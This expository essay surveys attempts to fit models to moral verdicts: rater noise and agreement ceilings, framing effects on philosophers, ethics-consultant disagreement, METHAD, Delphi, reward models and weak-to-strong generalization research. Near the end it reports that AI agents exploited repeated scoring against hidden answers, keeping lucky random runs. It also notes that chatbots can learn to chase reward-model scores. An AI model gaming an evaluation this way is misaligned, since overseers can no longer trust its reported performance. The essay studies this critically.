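Both studies used lay people recruited online, and nobody's kidney depended on the answers. Neither recruited doctors or ethicists.

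### The ceiling on agreement

Noise limits how well any model can appear to perform. Suppose the ethics consultant reads each file twice, months apart, and gives the same yes-or-no verdict 85% of the time. Suppose also that she has a settled view on every file, and that on each reading she departs from it by accident with the same probability $e$, independently of the other reading. Her two verdicts agree when both express her settled view or both are slips:

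$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.85$$

This gives $e \approx 0.08$, so each verdict departs from her settled view about 8% of the time. The two verdicts differ nearly twice as often, because a slip on either reading alone makes them differ.

If a model captured her settled view perfectly and the hospital tested it against one verdict per file, it would match only about 92% of her verdicts. The other 8% would be her slips, which no model of her settled view can predict. The model would still match her verdicts more often than she would if she judged the same files again. The 8% is the figure to compare with the kidney study's 6–20%, because Keswani and colleagues counted departures from the usual answer, not disagreements between pairs of answers.

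The 92% ceiling assumes that the consultant is equally likely to slip on every file. If she always gives the same verdict on 70% of files and chooses at random between two equally likely verdicts on the other 30%, she also repeats herself 85% of the time (all of the 70%, plus half of the 30%). But a model can then match only 85% of her verdicts, because it will be right on only half of the random ones. A repetition rate of 85% therefore puts the ceiling between 85% and 92%, depending on how evenly the slips are spread. People in both kidney studies were much less consistent on hard comparisons than on easy ones, so the lower part of this range is more realistic than 92%.

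The hospital could raise the highest score a model can reach by having the consultant read each test file three times and scoring the model against her majority verdict. If her slips were spread evenly across the files, a perfect model would then match that verdict about 98% of the time. The extra readings would not help on files where she is equally likely to decide either way.

### Drift over two weeks

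Slips at a steady rate limit a model's accuracy but do not reduce it further over time, whereas a change in the person's views would. To look for such a change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate formula to each person's answers in each session and compared the formulas' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement between a person's formulas, corrected for chance, fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −.12).

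Formulas fitted to different sets of 60 answers from the same person will differ somewhat even if the person has not changed. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much by inventing a decision-maker who always followed one fixed rule: choose the patient who has waited longer, then the one with more elderly dependents, and so on down a list. In the larger study, linear formulas fitted to different sets of this decision-maker's answers agreed on 89% of all possible comparisons. Formulas fitted to different sessions of the same real person agreed on 83%, and formulas for two different people agreed on 78%. Formulas for the same real person therefore disagreed on 17% of comparisons, but 11% disagreement arose even for a decision-maker whose rule never changed.

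Keswani and colleagues also divided their 404 participants at the median, once by how stable their answers were and once by how stable their formulas were. The two usually went together, with 147 people stable on both measures and 153 unstable on both. People with stable answers tended to rely more and more on their single most important feature as the sessions went on. People unstable on both measures used many features throughout and kept changing how much weight they gave each one. Another 55 people, who had unstable answers but stable formulas, also used many features but changed their weights little.

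The researchers then trained models to predict the answers. Neural networks trained separately for each person did better than GPT-2, an early language model, which they trained on everyone's pooled answers. One type of personal network had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. For GPT-2, the gap was 5 points.

Some of that gap is unavoidable because slips are unpredictable. But for the people who were unstable on both measures, errors also grew with the number of choices made since training, in three of the four sessions the researchers used as training data. A steady rate of slips would not cause this, so either these people's views were changing or they were becoming more careless.

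People who completed all five sessions also scored how much each feature had influenced them. These scores differed most from the fitted weights among people with the most stable answers, probably because they used only a few features but reported that more had mattered. The difference between groups was of borderline statistical significance, and it did not appear reliably when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in words. Still, people who judge consistently do not necessarily know what their judgments depend on.

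### Philosophers and the wording of a case

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, even though the philosophers had thought about moral cases for years. Their follow-up, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other fields.

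One scenario described a disease expected to kill 800 people. Some participants chose between a program that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Others read the same options described in terms of deaths. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of people saved, and 79% when they were described in terms of deaths. Among the other participants, the figures were 43% and 83%.

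Each philosopher saw only one of the two wordings, so we can't compare any individual's answers to both. But because the wordings were assigned at random, a gap of 47 percentage points means that at least about 47% of the philosophers would have answered differently under the other wording.

The order in which philosophers saw the cases also affected their judgments. In the "Switch" case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In the comparison case, someone saves the five by pushing a person into the boxcar's path or dropping the person through a trapdoor. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two cases as equally good or bad when Switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second.

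Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took nearly twice as long as the others, but wording and order affected their answers just as much. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or that their opinions had been stable beforehand.

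One defense of philosophical expertise is that experts should remember their answers to famous cases, as the philosopher Regina Rini argued in response to the 2012 study. Nobody would expect Peter Singer, who has written about global poverty for decades, to work out his view afresh when asked. Rini thinks the philosophers who shifted probably had no settled opinion, and that this does little harm as long as they do not build arguments on these reactions. The 2015 results count against this explanation, since philosophers who reported stable opinions shifted too. But Rini doubts that a survey question can identify those with stable opinions, because academics may be reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable.

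Another reply is that the first case may teach people something relevant to the second. Reading about pushing a man in front of a boxcar may draw attention to an easily overlooked feature of the Switch case, and changing one's verdict would then be reasonable. This is plausible for newcomers but less so for specialists who already know both cases. It also does not explain why wording affected responses to the first scenario a person read. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that this happens because people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that this reading should affect the second scenario as much as the first, but wording had a weaker effect on the second.

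Philosophers may resist some kinds of framing better than lay people do. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and lay people on five framing effects. Across all five, framing affected both groups, and the somewhat smaller effect among philosophers could have been due to chance. The philosophers were clearly susceptible to the saved-or-die wording. In another case, a man can lure a shark away from five swimmers and toward a fisherman. Lay people's answers depended on whether the question mentioned the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed, but philosophers' answers did not clearly depend on this. Horvath and Wiegmann regard this as a real advantage, though it would not be statistically significant after correcting for having tested five effects. They add that nobody can tell without testing which effects philosophers will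 resist.

These experiments show that expertise and a short pause don't reliably keep moral verdicts from changing. They used artificial puzzles and brief answers, though, so they don't measure how often a consultant with a full file and an afternoon to think would change her verdict.

If the wording of the hospital's files varies haphazardly, it adds noise to the judgments a model is fitted to. But if every file describes a refused amputation in terms of the death it will cause, the wording gives those judgments a shared bias.

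### Ethics consultants and committees given the same case

Most evidence about hospital ethics consultants concerns whether they agree with each other. One survey asked attendees at an annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation, most of them ethics consultants, about a patient in a persistent vegetative state. The case had seven versions, which varied the patient's advance directive (written instructions about future treatment) and the family's wishes. Respondents largely agreed only when the directive and the family both favored stopping life-prolonging treatment, in which case 93% recommended stopping all of it. Their recommendations varied considerably on the other six versions. No respondent followed the directive in every version, and their recommendations depended partly on whether they would want such treatment themselves.

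Ethics committees can also disagree with one another after discussing the same case. Pedersen, Akre and Førde (2009), in *What is happening during case deliberations in clinical ethics committees?*, observed nine Norwegian hospital committees discussing the same written case. Their conclusions varied and seemed to depend on members' interpretations, experience and knowledge. The committees sometimes neglected important aspects of the case, and their discussions tended to be more systematic when they followed a set procedure and used a blackboard. In a separate exercise, all of Norway's clinical ethics committees received a written end-of-life case. They also reached different conclusions, and some did not know enough about the law.

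Better information could remove some of these differences. A committee that has misunderstood the law can look it up. Consultants may also start from different materials. Turner, Brummett and Salter found in *On what grounds?* that the references consultants cited overlapped little, even on the same topic, but they leave open whether this reflects real disagreement about what to recommend.

Other disagreements are likely to remain even when everyone knows the facts. *Bioethicists Today* (2024) surveyed 824 American bioethicists and found that their general moral commitments predicted their views on particular issues, which would not happen if they answered at random. The companion summary, *Survey: bioethicists’ views on bioethical issues*, reports that 59% thought it permissible for clinicians to help patients end their own lives. There was more agreement on abortion and on paying for organs: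 87% considered abortion permissible, and only 15% thought the same of paying for organs. People who agree on these general questions may still disagree about a particular patient.

A single round of answers also mixes real disagreement with noise. Two consultants with identical settled views who each made random errors on 8% of files would give different verdicts on about 15% of them. To find out how much of the disagreement between two consultants is real, researchers would have to give both of them the same files more than once.

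### Lapses, changes of mind and lasting disagreement

Verdicts can vary for three reasons, which call for different responses. A *lapse* is a verdict that departs from the expert's own settled view, for instance because of fatigue. A *change of mind* replaces that view with another after reflection. *Lasting disagreement* is a difference between two experts' settled views, and it can occur without a lapse by either.

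Suppose the hospital has 100 past files that are identical in every recorded cue. The verdict was "permissible" in 70 of them and "not permissible" in 30. Here are three ways this could have come about:

| How the verdicts arose | What a faithful model would report |
|---|---|
| One consultant thinks operating is permissible but lapses 30% of the time | Permissible |
| One consultant said "permissible" 70 times, reconsidered, and has said "not permissible" ever since | Not permissible |
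| Ten consultants judged ten files each; seven always said "permissible" and three never did | A lasting split, seven to three |

In all three situations, a procedure that fits verdicts to cues receives the same data, one set of cues with 70 yeses and 30 noes, so it must produce the same model. If it minimizes squared error, the model forecasts 0.7 each time. If the hospital then converts that forecast to a yes or no, the answer is "permissible", even for the consultant who has concluded that it is not. Collecting another thousand verdicts in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 0.7 more precise.

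Recording who gave each verdict, and when, would help show the split among the ten consultants and the change in one consultant's answers after the seventieth file. It would not show why her answers changed. The participants in the kidney study who came to rely on one main feature may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices, and they consider this a basic limitation of learning from choices alone. The right correction depends on the reason for the change. Giving more weight to recent verdicts makes sense if the consultant has thought the question through, but not if she is tired, because the model would then copy her less careful judgments.

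## Systems that have been fitted to moral verdicts

Researchers have fitted programs to moral verdicts since the mid-2000s. The clinical programs use one agreed answer per case, so their data cannot show whether an expert would give the same answer twice. Ethicists supplied the labels (the answers a program learns to reproduce) for some systems, and paid members of the public supplied them for others, so two accuracy figures may measure agreement with different kinds of people.

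### Rules learned from a few ethicists' answers

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a system that handles a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The correct answers came from a 1989 book by philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views the team considered representative.

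The program receives numbers rather than a description of the case. They rate how far each action satisfies or violates three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Only 18 different cases are possible on these scales, and the team trained the program on four. Each number in the table is the score for accepting the refusal minus the score for trying again, so positive numbers favor accepting.

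| What the patient refuses, and why | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
| Medicine for the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumors about its safety | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he has convinced himself the cancer is gone | −2 | −2 | +2 | Try again |
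| Simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, apparently because of depression | 0 | −4 | +2 | Try again |

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a set of conditions that fits every training example. It learned that the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life. Otherwise, the worker should accept it.

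A weighted sum of the three numbers cannot reproduce even these four answers. Let $h$, $g$ and $a$ be the weights on avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy. The religious refusal requires $3a > 4(h+g)$, and the chemotherapy refusal requires $h+g > a$. These cannot both hold if $a$ is positive. If $a$ is zero or negative, the other two cases conflict, because the virus requires $a > g$ and the facial growth requires $2g > a$. The sum fails because a fully autonomous refusal decides the case whatever the harm, but the scale puts full autonomy only one point above partial autonomy. Recoding would solve this, as it did for publication counts in hiring. If "fully autonomous" is a separate yes-or-no cue with a large enough weight, a weighted sum gives the same answers as the learned rule in all 18 cases.

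Anderson and colleagues report that the rule also gives the right answers in the 14 cases they did not use for training. But the project's own sources decided those answers, so the result shows that the rule extends the team's judgments, not that other ethicists share them. The rule also covers a narrower question than the one the surgeons face in the amputation case. Under the rule, they should try again to persuade the woman, because her refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to her death. The rule does not determine whether they may operate if she still refuses.

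*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) turned the method into a tool for any type of dilemma. An ethicist enters cases one at a time, names the features that matter in each and chooses the better action. If two cases have identical features but opposite verdicts, the program flags a contradiction, whereas a regression would average the two verdicts. The ethicist then has to add a feature or a finer scale that separates the cases.

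One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. The learning works by raising thresholds:

1. A driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the ethicist decides that the car should not take over. Not taking over scores the same as taking over on preventing collisions and staying in lane, and 2 points better on respecting the driver's autonomy. The program writes this as (0, 0, 2), and the reverse comparison as (0, 0, −2).
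2. The program starts with a rule so permissive that it ranks every action above every other. It raises the minimum for autonomy to −1, which excludes the reverse comparison and keeps the correct one.
3. A driver drifts in and out of the lane for no reason, and the ethicist decides that the car should take over. This comparison is (0, 2, −2), which the rule wrongly excludes.
4. The program tightens the existing clause and adds a second one, under which an action is better if it does at least 1 point better on staying in lane.

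After six cases the rule had five alternative clauses, any one of which was enough to rank one action above another. Suppose a car will hit a pedestrian if it stays in its lane but not if it swerves. One clause ranks staying above swerving because it keeps the car in its lane, and another ranks swerving above staying because it prevents harm. None of the six cases had involved a conflict between staying in lane and preventing harm. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything and expect more cases to refine the rule.

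Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules by asking five ethicists 28 questions from four domains. The ethicists gave the same answer as the rules 123 times out of 140, or 88%. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the rules every time. The other four agreed with them on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were training cases, so the test mostly measured whether other ethicists shared the original verdicts, and only partly whether the rules extended to new cases. On every question, most of the five agreed with the rule. The most contested domain was MedEthEx's dilemma, in which a patient refuses treatment. Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree, and they consider autonomous systems less likely in this domain.

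### METHAD and the patient who refuses

METHAD, a "medical ethics advisor" from the Technical University of Munich, covers a wider range of clinical dilemmas. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, took 69 cases from published casebooks, partly to avoid reproducing the habits of one hospital or country. They rejected court rulings because law and ethics can differ, and public surveys because a survey cannot convey the detail of a clinical case. The casebooks often suggested an answer. Where they did not, the institute's ethics team supplied the decision it thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach, so those labels are experts' predictions of what other experts would decide.

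A METHAD user describes each case by answering 20 questions. Some cover the patient's prospects with and without the treatment, the chance of benefit or harm, and whether the patient cares more about length or quality of life. Others cover the patient's age, capacity to decide, earlier written instructions and any relative who speaks for them. For the woman with gangrene, the user could enter her capacity as "moderately capable" instead of choosing between yes and no. If her daughter were acting as her surrogate, the user would also enter how well the daughter knew her mother's wishes. Meier and colleagues left out fairness to other patients because countries and ethical theories differ on how to distribute medical resources.

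The program is a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a small network in which every node stands for something an ethicist can name, such as "autonomy" or "quality of life". METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 links. Each link has a positive or negative weight. At each step, a node adds up the values of the nodes that feed into it, multiplied by the weights, and an S-shaped function $S$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

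$$x_i(t+1) = S\Big(\sum_j w_{ji}\,x_j(t)\Big)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the value of node $i$ at step $t$, and $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the link from node $j$ to node $i$. The calculation repeats until the values settle. The value of the last node is then the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favor).

The ethicists helped choose the nodes and links, and a *genetic algorithm* found the weights. It begins with many random sets of weights and keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the labels. It then combines them into new sets, makes occasional random changes, and repeats this until the results stop improving. The team also added copies of the cases with a single value changed, so that the weights would reflect which inputs matter.

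Meier and colleagues trained METHAD on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, rotating the thirds so that every case was tested once. They repeated the training ten times for each split and averaged the results. A recommendation of 0.5 or more counted as approval.

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement, training | Agreement, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
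| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All cases | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The drop from 92% to 75% suggests that METHAD partly learned the peculiarities of its training cases. There were 46 of these (two-thirds of 69), fewer than the number of weights, although the altered copies provided more examples. Dawes's rule of thumb of 15 to 20 cases per cue would require at least 300 cases for 20 inputs, and Meier and colleagues also say that METHAD needs hundreds more.

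The 75% figure is hard to judge because the article does not give the share of labels that favored treatment, so readers cannot compare METHAD with a program that always gives the more common answer. The team also did not measure how often ethicists agree with one another on these cases, which would show how much room for improvement remains. The cutoff at 0.5 ignores how far a recommendation is from its label, so 0.45 counts as wrong if the label is 0.6, while 0.55 counts as right if the label is 1.0. On average, the recommendations differed from the labels by 0.23 in the test cases and 0.11 in the training cases.

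METHAD's most revealing error concerned competent patients who refuse a treatment that would greatly benefit them, such as a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Most ethicists hold that doctors must respect such a refusal even if the patient will die, but METHAD's recommendations were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too far toward treatment. Meier and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which many cases paired a likely large gain in life expectancy and few side effects with a strong recommendation to treat. The data contained too little for the program to learn that a competent refusal can outweigh those benefits.

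A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the benefit of a treatment adds 1 to the total in ordinary cases and 3 when the treatment is life-saving, and a competent refusal subtracts 2. An ordinary refusal then totals −1, which the S-shaped function turns into 0.27, a recommendation against treatment. A refusal of life-saving treatment totals +1, which becomes 0.73, a recommendation to treat a competent patient against their will. If nearly all the refusals in the training data are ordinary, a weight of −2 fits well, and training does not move it toward the −4 that the rarer case needs.

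The team fixed the error by adding variations of the cases in which autonomy decided the outcome. In one published example from the corrected version, the recommendation rises at first because the medical benefit is large, then falls once the calculation includes the patient's capacity to refuse. The agreement figures for refusals, 100% in training and 92% in testing, appear to come from this version.

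The ethicists could recognize and repair the mistake because they already knew the right answer. They wrote new examples to teach the program a principle they held, so METHAD's training data are no longer just a record of how committees decided past cases. An error would be harder to notice if it followed a less familiar pattern or if the ethicists shared it. In principle, METHAD also cannot do better than the committees it imitates if their answers are the standard.

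Meier and colleagues suggest using METHAD to teach students or to give patients and relatives informal guidance. They do not plan to let it work unsupervised. IEAI, the Munich institute that funded the work, lists the project as finished on its web page, *METHAD*.

### Delphi and the crowd

Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021, answers questions about everyday conduct in ordinary English. Its training labels came from members of the public, not ethicists. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the Delphi paper, describes most of the labelers as educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

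The training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments that the team assembled from four existing collections. Some are not separate human verdicts, because the team turned statements into questions, combined actions with different circumstances, and reversed statements. For example, the team reversed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to produce "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and changed the answer to match.

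Delphi began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Jiang and colleagues took UNICORN, a version of T5 further trained on common-sense questions, and trained it to predict the crowd's answers. A user types a situation, and Delphi classes it as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion and adds a short comment. For example, it answers "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

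Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi is 92.8% accurate. They sampled 1,000 test examples and asked three crowdworkers to rate each of Delphi's answers as plausible or not, with the majority deciding. This is a fairly lenient test, since people can find an answer plausible even if they would have given a different one. Many of the situations are also easy, and the team describes one of the four source collections as made up of unambiguous moral situations. METHAD's cases came from casebooks, which tend to include the hard ones, so Delphi's higher score does not mean that its method is better.

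Delphi scored 86.9% when trained on only 0.1% of the examples, compared with 93.2% when trained on all of them, so most of what it needed was probably already in the language model it was built on. OpenAI's GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, scored 60.2% on the same kind of test without examples and 82.8% after seeing 30. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 79.5% without examples. Some of Delphi's advantage may therefore come from having learned how this crowd words and classifies its answers.

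Delphi also reproduced the crowd's biases. The team combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, but about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall rate to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore reflect how these groups are treated, rather than how they should be treated. Delphi also accepted eating with the left hand in India, where many people consider it unclean.

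To reduce these errors, the team collected new crowd judgments on questions that users had put to a public version of Delphi, many of them about race, gender and other identities. The answers of a retrained model, Delphi+, denied rights in 0.7% of the statements, compared with 1.3% for Delphi. Another version, Delphi-Hybrid, breaks a situation into parts, checks Delphi's answers against ten general moral rules, such as "do not kill", and then chooses the verdict with the fewest conflicts. Its accuracy was 3.7 percentage points higher than Delphi's on morally charged questions designed to mislead the system, but 2 points lower on the ordinary test.

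These repairs are relevant to a dispute about what Delphi is for. Jiang and colleagues say that it describes what a group of Americans judges to be right or wrong, and that it is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. Critics answer that it also prescribes. Its answers take the form "it's wrong", with no indication of whose opinion this is, and the researchers included one of the four source collections specifically to counteract social bias.

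The human-rights test illustrates the critics' point more clearly. If the crowd is prejudiced against homeless people, a model that reproduces the prejudice describes the crowd accurately. It fails only by the standard that everyone has these rights, which is a good standard but one the researchers brought from outside the data. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowd judgments need correction from general principles, following the philosopher John Rawls, who held that ethical theory should work from both particular judgments and principles. Combining the two is defensible as long as users know that the corrected versions of Delphi do more than predict what people would say.

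### Reward models as models of raters

Developers of chatbots now fit models to human verdicts as a routine part of training. A rater typically compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developers then train a *reward model*, a network that gives every answer a score $r$, so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

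$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If 70% of raters prefer $A$, the best-fitting difference in scores is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The chatbot is then trained to produce answers that score highly.

A reward model is a model of its raters, just as Goldberg's formulas were models of his psychologists. Its score does not show whether the minority choices were slips or firm preferences, as with the hospital's 70 yeses and 30 noes. Raters also rarely judge only the ethics of an answer. They may choose one because it is kinder, more accurate or better written, and a single choice does not show which of these reasons mattered. Further training can make the reward model's errors worse, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever scores well, including answers the raters would not have liked.

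Many developers also use *automated judges*, language models that grade other models' answers. Some are fitted to human ratings and others follow written instructions. A related type of reward model grades the individual steps of an argument. *DC-W2S* (2026) trains one for reasoning in biology. Because step-by-step labels from specialists are expensive there, it starts from cheaper, noisier labels and selects the examples that seem most useful for training.

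In recent work on large models, ethicists have mostly helped to test the models rather than supplied verdicts for training them. For example, 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, contributed to *MoReBench* (2025), which tests models' moral reasoning using expert-written scoring criteria. Among the clinical systems, MedEthEx used four expert verdicts and METHAD used 69, far fewer than the crowd judgments used for Delphi. A hospital that wanted to train a large network on its consultants' verdicts would need to know how such a network handles labels that are scarce and sometimes wrong.

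### Large models with weaker supervisors

Research on *weak-to-strong generalization* addresses this question. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained large language models on labels from smaller, less accurate ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The large models often became more accurate than their supervisors. This resembles the earlier finding about formulas and clinicians, but here the imitator is a network that could in principle also learn its supervisor's mistakes.

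Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain when a student improves on its supervisor. Their mathematics covers students that learn by fitting weights to fixed features, with plenty of examples. Let $f$ be the correct answers and $f+e$ the supervisor's labels, so that $e$ is the supervisor's error. Split both $f$ and $e$ into a part that the student can represent ("in") and a part that it cannot ("out"). Writing $\|\cdot\|^2$ for the average square over all cases, the errors are

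$$\text{supervisor: } \|e_{in}\|^2 + \|e_{out}\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } \|e_{in}\|^2 + \|f_{out}\|^2$$

The student and the supervisor share $e_{in}$, the supervisor's mistakes that the student can learn. The student avoids the supervisor's other mistakes, $e_{out}$, but misses $f_{out}$, the part of the truth it cannot represent. It is more accurate than the supervisor when $\|e_{out}\|^2$ is larger than $\|f_{out}\|^2$. Goldberg described this trade-off between removing noise and losing valid patterns.

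The supervisors' accuracy alone does not determine whether the student will be more accurate than they are. Li and Cai give an example of two situations in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5. In the first, the student's error is 3 because it cannot represent the supervisors' largest mistakes. In the second, it can represent those mistakes, and its error is 6.

A large network can represent much more than a weighted sum of five cues, so it captures more of what the experts get right but also reproduces more of their mistakes. Random slips are still likely to average out over many cases, provided that the network does not memorize individual labels, but it can learn errors that follow a pattern. Suppose consultants judge a refused amputation differently when the notes describe the refusal in terms of the death it will cause. A language model given the full notes can learn to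 respond to that wording as the consultants did, whereas a formula that receives only the patient's age, prognosis and capacity cannot.

Other research supports this distinction between noise and patterned error. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students trained on weak labels still do worse than students trained on correct ones, and cites theory that attributes the gap partly to systematic mistakes the students inherit. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study supervisors that have learned a misleading association because some group was rare in their training data. When a student fails to improve on such a supervisor, they suggest retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This helped consistently in their experiments and required no group labels.

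Adding more supervisors does not remove a bias they all share. Li and Cai show that disagreements between supervisors reveal how their errors differ but not the error they have in common. If ten consultants all rate operations 2 points too permissible, their ratings are the same as they would be if operations really were 2 points more permissible and the consultants were right. Telling these situations apart requires at least a few cases whose correct answers are known. Li and Cai work out how many such cases are needed, but in clinical ethics there is usually no independent way to obtain even one.

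The most striking recent result comes from an experiment that did have such answers. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on labels from one with half a billion. One task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. They measured the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

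If the supervisor were right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels were right 80% of the time, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5 would mean that a student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 70% of the time. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents, copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97.

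On this task, the student therefore did almost as well with the weak labels as it would have with correct ones. But the result depended on a lot of searching. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score based on the hidden correct answers. They sometimes exploited this, for example by trying many random starting points and keeping the one that happened to score best. The best method also worked on mathematics and computer code, but another method that had done well failed on code. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's own judgments well enough.

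The method relies on those judgments. Before training the student on the weak labels, it prompts the student to judge each pair of answers, using several wordings, and checks how stable the judgment is. It then estimates how likely the weak label is to be wrong, combines the label and the student's judgment into a probability for each answer, and trains the student on the result. This makes sense when the student is more accurate than its supervisor and a test can confirm it. If a hospital used the method on its consultants' verdicts, the method would partly replace the verdicts it rated as doubtful with judgments the network had picked up from its earlier training. Some of the replaced verdicts would be lapses, but others might be the considered judgment of someone who had sat with the patient, and the hospital would have no answer key to tell them apart.

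## Whether a model can beat the experts when no outcome shows who was right

Some philosophers object to the whole approach because no outcome shows who was right. In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, a reply to the article on METHAD, the clinical ethics program trained on casebook verdicts, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) argued that a model that learns only from committees' verdicts can become as good as the committees but no better. They are right that nobody could confirm that such a model was better. It still might be, because removing noise brings verdicts closer to the truth on average, even if nobody knows what the truth is.

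### The comparison with cancer detection

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues start from programs that detect lung cancer on scans better than radiologists do. The training scans that developers label as showing cancer include some from patients whose radiologist saw nothing at the time but whose cancer was found later. The program can therefore learn early signs that radiologists miss.

Pancreatic cancer provides newer examples. *Challenges of early detection of pancreatic cancer* describes a 2022 study that used scans taken before patients were diagnosed and scans of similar people without the disease. The best program correctly classified 95% of the early cancer scans and 90% of the others, and told the two groups apart better than two radiologists did. Medical Daily's *AI Is Now Detecting Cancer Years Before Doctors Can* (2026) reports that a Mayo Clinic system found the disease up to three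 years before diagnosis, at nearly twice the specialists' rate. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review of the field, found no proof that using such programs helps patients live longer. But the later diagnoses do show which readings of the scans were correct.

No later finding, such as a diagnosis, shows whether an ethics committee's verdict was right. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues conclude that a program like METHAD could at best learn to "emulate the decisions of ethics committees, but not exceed them." They think such a program could still be useful when there is no time to convene a committee. But they doubt that anyone would be justified in relying on it, since nobody could expect it to be right more often than a committee.

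### Students of unreliable teachers

The objection assumes that errors in the training labels become errors in the model. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (*Who Said What*, 2017) tested this with pictures of handwritten digits, for which the correct labels are known. Before training a small neural network, they replaced some of the labels with wrong digits chosen at random. The network misread 1.01% of new digits when all the training labels were correct, 2.29% when half were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

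The network could learn from a teacher who was usually wrong, because the errors were spread across the nine other digits. With 80% of the labels wrong, a picture of a 7 had a 20% chance of being labeled "7" and only about a 9% chance of getting each other label. The right label was therefore still the most common one among similar pictures. A yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer, so the teacher has to be right more than half the time.

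A model trained to imitate experts can even outperform the best of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on records of online chess games. Models trained only on players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 reached a rating of about 1,500. The team also proved when this can happen, assuming that every expert is equally likely to supply each answer. A model that gives each answer as often as the experts did cannot do better on average than the best expert. To do better, it has to choose the most common answer, which amounts to a majority vote, and that answer has to be better on average than the best expert's. The advantage in chess came mostly from a small number of positions, probably those in which individual players blundered in different ways.

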